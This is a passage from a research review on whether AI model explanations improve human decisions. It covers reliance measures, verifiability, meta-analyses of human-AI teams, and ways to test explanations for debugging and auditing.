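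Next, 43 people reviewed statements that the first model had got wrong, with a warning that the model was probably mistaken. Their F1 score on 73 answers was only 34.2%. Errors in the answer key were partly responsible. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of these examples and changed the official answers for 11 of them, which raised participants' score on the 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. The researcher changed an answer only when a participant's reasoning supported the change, so the corrections could only raise the score. Still, anyone testing people on a model's mistakes should check the answer key first, because an apparent mistake may be an error in the key.

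With perfect deferral, people would review 237 of 2,091 statements, which would take about 14 hours instead of 123. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues estimate that the combined score would be 92.6%, even if people scored only 34.2% on the statements they reviewed. This supports deferral rather than explanations, and it depends on a deferral model that does not yet exist.

### Measuring reliance

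If a person and a model give the same answer, the person may have relied on the model or may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by having people answer alone, then see the model's output and answer again. They define two measures:

relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the model's correct answer / cases in which only the model was right at first

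relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps their own correct answer / cases in which only the person was right at first

Both range from 0 to 1. Suppose an editor and a classifier each label 100 reviews, and the editor then makes a final decision on each one. The invented results are:

| Who was right at first | Reviews | Correct in the end without explanations | Correct in the end with explanations |
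|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Only the classifier | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Only the editor | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 72 |

Explanations raise relative AI reliance from 18/30 (60%) to 24/30 (80%) but reduce relative self-reliance from 12/20 (60%) to 8/20 (40%). Accuracy rises from 70% to 72%. Alone, the editor would have got 60% and the classifier 70%, so only the version with explanations beats both, a result researchers call complementary performance.

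Explanations led the editor to make six more corrections, but they also raised the number of wrong acceptances, where the editor gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, from 8 to 12. Reporting only the accuracy would hide this increase. If a wrong acceptance does more than one and a half times as much harm as a missed correction, the editor is better off without explanations.

The result also depends on how often the classifier and the editor are each right. Suppose the editor behaves the same way, but the classifier alone is right on 20 reviews and the editor alone on 30. Without explanations, the total is still 40 + 12 + 18 = 70. With them, it is 40 + 16 + 12 = 68, so the same explanations now reduce accuracy.

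This analysis needs the editor's first answers because a correct final label doesn't show that the classifier helped. Without explanations, the editor's final label was correct in 58 of the 70 cases where the classifier was right (83%), but in 40 of those 58 cases the editor's first answer was already correct. However, asking for a first answer changes the task, since people may be more reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it.

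Schemmer and colleagues used these measures with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time. One group saw only the model's output, and the other also saw LIME highlights. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a result of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance moved from 72% to 69%. The fall in self-reliance was not significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of about 10 points, so the researchers' conclusion that people did not simply follow the model more often is too strong. Final accuracy was 56% with highlights and 54% without, and neither was significantly better than people's unaided accuracy.

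*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows a clearer trade-off. When explanations included examples, relative AI reliance was 0.3 to 33 percentage points higher than with feature-based explanations, and relative self-reliance was 1 to 25 points lower than with no explanation. As in the invented case, people accepted more of the model's correct answers but gave up more of their own.

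Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three competing ways to assess reliance and finds little research on whether they are valid in different fields. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to any measure that depends on whether the model turned out to be right. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time. Deferring to the model is sensible, but such a measure counts it as a failure whenever the model is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when the person follows whichever is more likely to be correct, their own judgment or the model's.

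They also object that good reliance does not guarantee good decisions. For example, two people might sort images into 1,000 classes using a model that is right 10% of the time, with explanations that always reveal whether it is right. One person is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. Both rely on the model perfectly, but the first reaches 82% accuracy (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and the second 55%. Testers should therefore report accuracy as well as reliance.

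### When people and the model are equally good

If a model is much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it will improve their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations used such models. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, but the model alone was right 87% of the time, so using its answers without human involvement would have been the most accurate option.

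Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the model was right 84% of the time. Participants earned a little for every correct answer and a bonus if their accuracy exceeded 90%, a level they could not reach by copying the model.

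The comparison group saw the model's output and confidence. Other groups also saw LIME highlights for the predicted label, highlights for both labels, or highlights for both labels only when the model was unsure. Some groups saw explanations that a person had written or selected. Each condition had about 100 participants.

On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the model scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the model's output and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted label. No explanation, including those chosen by a person, significantly improved accuracy over the output and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews,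 explanations appeared to help when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious.

Participants liked some of the explanations anyway. On the beer reviews, 70% found the model's help useful when it came with human-selected highlights, compared with 57% when it came with only the model's confidence.

The main weakness of this study is that participants took only about 17 seconds to judge each review. People who can judge a review that quickly have little reason to study an explanation, so the two review tasks may not meet the effort requirement. The logic questions took around a minute each, but explanations did not help there either.

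### Explanations that let people check the answer

To explain these failures, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check whether the model's answer is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

If a model predicts that a maze has a route to the exit, checking this without help means solving the maze, but if the explanation draws the route, anyone can trace it in seconds. Similarly, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check an answer about where Albert Einstein was born. In a long film review, however, highlighted praise for the special effects can faithfully show why a classifier answered "positive" but leave out a final paragraph that calls the film terrible. A person still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the label is right.

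Even a good type of explanation may help readers confirm a correct answer without helping them identify a wrong one. Suppose a model explains its answer to a maze by showing a route, and the route goes through a wall. The reader knows that the explanation is bad, but the maze may still have another route, so rejecting the model's answer could mean rejecting a correct one. To find out, the reader still has to solve the maze.

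Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier studies. In five, explanations produced complementary performance, meaning that people and the model together did better than either alone. All five used explanations that let people verify the model's answer. In three more, people and the model together also did better than either alone, but they did equally well without explanations. The other 21 showed no complementary performance. In all 24 of these remaining results, the explanations did not allow verification.

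Fok and Weld found this pattern by classifying explanations in studies whose results were already published, so knowing the results could have influenced their judgments. One of the five successes, a quiz study, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among those where the model would have done better alone. In a stronger test, independent judges would rate before the experiment how easy each answer is to check.

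*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when an explanation only seems to let people check the model's answer. Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which people write true and false statements designed to fool others. Some participants read ten passages from Wikipedia, and others read a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. ChatGPT's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

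| What participants saw | Accuracy | Minutes per claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | not stated | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 2.53 | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 1.01 | 87% | 35% |

Explanations saved people a minute and a half per claim without reducing overall accuracy. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse than with no help. Several participants wrote that quotations from the passages made an explanation convincing, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

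Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One showed ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side, and the other showed its explanation together with the passages. Both made people less likely to accept wrong explanations, but neither made their judgments more accurate than the passages alone did.

The study did not test people who saw only ChatGPT's verdict, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the explanation. Someone who accepted every verdict would also have scored 78%, more than people scored with the explanations.

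The contract study suggests a limit to the verification argument. Highlighting the right clause should make a statement easier to check, and some participants did find the highlights helpful for locating relevant text, even when the model's answer was wrong. But their decisions were no better, perhaps because the clauses were harder to interpret than to find.

Faithfulness matters less when an explanation is meant to help people make decisions. For example, a route through a maze that leads to the exit is just as useful even if it isn't the one the model found.

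### Results across many studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, can show whether these findings are typical. They usually express an effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined about 370 results from 106 experiments with many kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) emphasises how much this depends on which of the two is stronger. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than people alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

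The same researchers have since used AI agents to run and automatically update a meta-analysis limited to generative AI, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The October 2026 version includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), though the second figure comes from only 171 results. The agents also extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors.

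AutoAnalysis also found that people gained more from AI when it provided an explanation. This is compatible with the experiments above because the gain is measured against people working with no AI at all. Explanations can increase that gain just by persuading people to follow a model that performs better than they do. Studies with explanations may also differ from the others in their tasks or models, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. An earlier meta-analysis used the more relevant comparison. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as finding that AI help improved performance, but that adding explanations to the model's predictions brought no further improvement.

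A November 2026 experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows how explanations can raise accuracy without improving judgment. They had 240 people assess used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw written explanations, and some saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. The explanations made people follow the advice more often, which raised accuracy because the advice was right 75% of the time. They did not help people override bad advice.

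Seeing the two separate assessments agree also led participants to follow the combined advice more often, even though the researchers had arranged for the advice to be equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, showing them made no difference.

Sun studied people who could use both an AI's explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who used the explanations more reported relying on the AI more (a correlation of 0.26), while those who used the evidence more reported relying on the AI less. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that people wrongly accepted the AI's output less often with passages than with explanations. But it does not show that reading evidence makes people cautious, since cautious people may choose to read it.

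Even if explanations mainly persuade, they may still help people who trust a model too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. A good result would be a rise in relative AI reliance without an equal fall in relative self-reliance.

### Debugging, auditing and contesting decisions

The studies so far tested people making one decision at a time. Fok and Weld limit their argument to explanations used for such decisions, and suggest that explanations may be better suited to judging a model as a whole. If a model that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor learns little about whether the patient has cancer, but a developer learns that the model may fail at other hospitals and can fix the model. The developer needs a faithful explanation, but not one that verifies the diagnosis.

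Herrewijnen and colleagues argue more broadly for judging self-explanations by their actionability, or how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest comparing people with and without explanations on accuracy, time, workload and harmful overrides, and checking whether non-experts know when to trust an output, override it or ask for review. Their opinion paper offers no evidence that self-explanations pass these tests.

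Most of the direct evidence comes from practitioners' own reports. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of the 34 respondents had used explanations for debugging. Most respondents found explanations helpful, but Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

Some experiments described earlier provide indirect support. The word lists that helped people change a hotel review classifier's labels gave them the kind of knowledge a developer needs to find a shortcut. But self-explanations did not help judges predict what causes unexpected behavior in real conversations, and experts trusted a discriminatory bail model after seeing an explanation designed to deceive. Explanations may therefore reveal known types of fault but miss surprising or hidden ones.

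Existing methods are enough to test whether explanations improve people's decisions. A researcher can plant faults in some models, leave others sound, and randomly assign developers or auditors to work with or without explanations. The sound models are needed because explanations may simply make people more suspicious. Suppose each group of auditors examines 20 faulty models and 20 sound ones. Without explanations, auditors flag 10 of the faulty models and 2 of the sound ones. With explanations, they flag 16 of the faulty models and 8 of the sound ones. Both groups are right about 28 of the 40 models, but explanations have increased both the faults found and the false alarms. That is an improvement only if missing a fault is worse than investigating a sound model unnecessarily.

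To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, a researcher could use the credit notices from earlier. The researcher would put a mistake in an applicant's record, such as the wrong figure for credit use, and measure how many people find it with each kind of notice. A notice that lists only late payments and recent inquiries should help few people find this mistake, even if its reasons are faithful, because it doesn't mention credit use.

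### Results that go out of date

Usefulness is harder to measure than faithfulness because it depends on who uses the explanation, for which task and with which model.

Results from crowd workers may not apply to professionals. In AutoAnalysis, crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. But experts can still follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave wrong suggestions. Experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

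The model changes fastest of all. When Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues replaced the best earlier model for the contract task with Flan-T5, the average F1 score on supported and contradicted statements rose from 59.6 to 84.1. The model's help had barely been worth having before, but now it made sense to use it. A further improvement could make the model too good for people to add anything. Current models are much stronger than Flan-T5 or the version of ChatGPT that Si and colleagues tested.

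Better models also make bad advice harder to study. If a model is wrong on 1% of cases, a tester needs about 20,000 ordinary decisions to observe 200 responses to a wrong output. The tester can include a larger share of wrong outputs, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but people who see a mistake in half the cases may become more suspicious than they would be in real use.

Researchers can make their results last longer by publishing accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong. Si and colleagues did this, so readers can recalculate the result for another model. If a is the share of claims that the model gets right, then

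accuracy with explanations = 0.87a + 0.35(1 − a)

accuracy with passages = 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

People do equally well with explanations and passages when a is about 0.70. Below that, they do better with passages. At ChatGPT's 0.78, they do about 2 points better with explanations, and with a model that is right 95% of the time, the advantage would be nearly 7 points. The last estimate assumes that people respond to the better model's mistakes as they did to ChatGPT's. They may not, because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, and people who have seen it succeed many times may stop checking.
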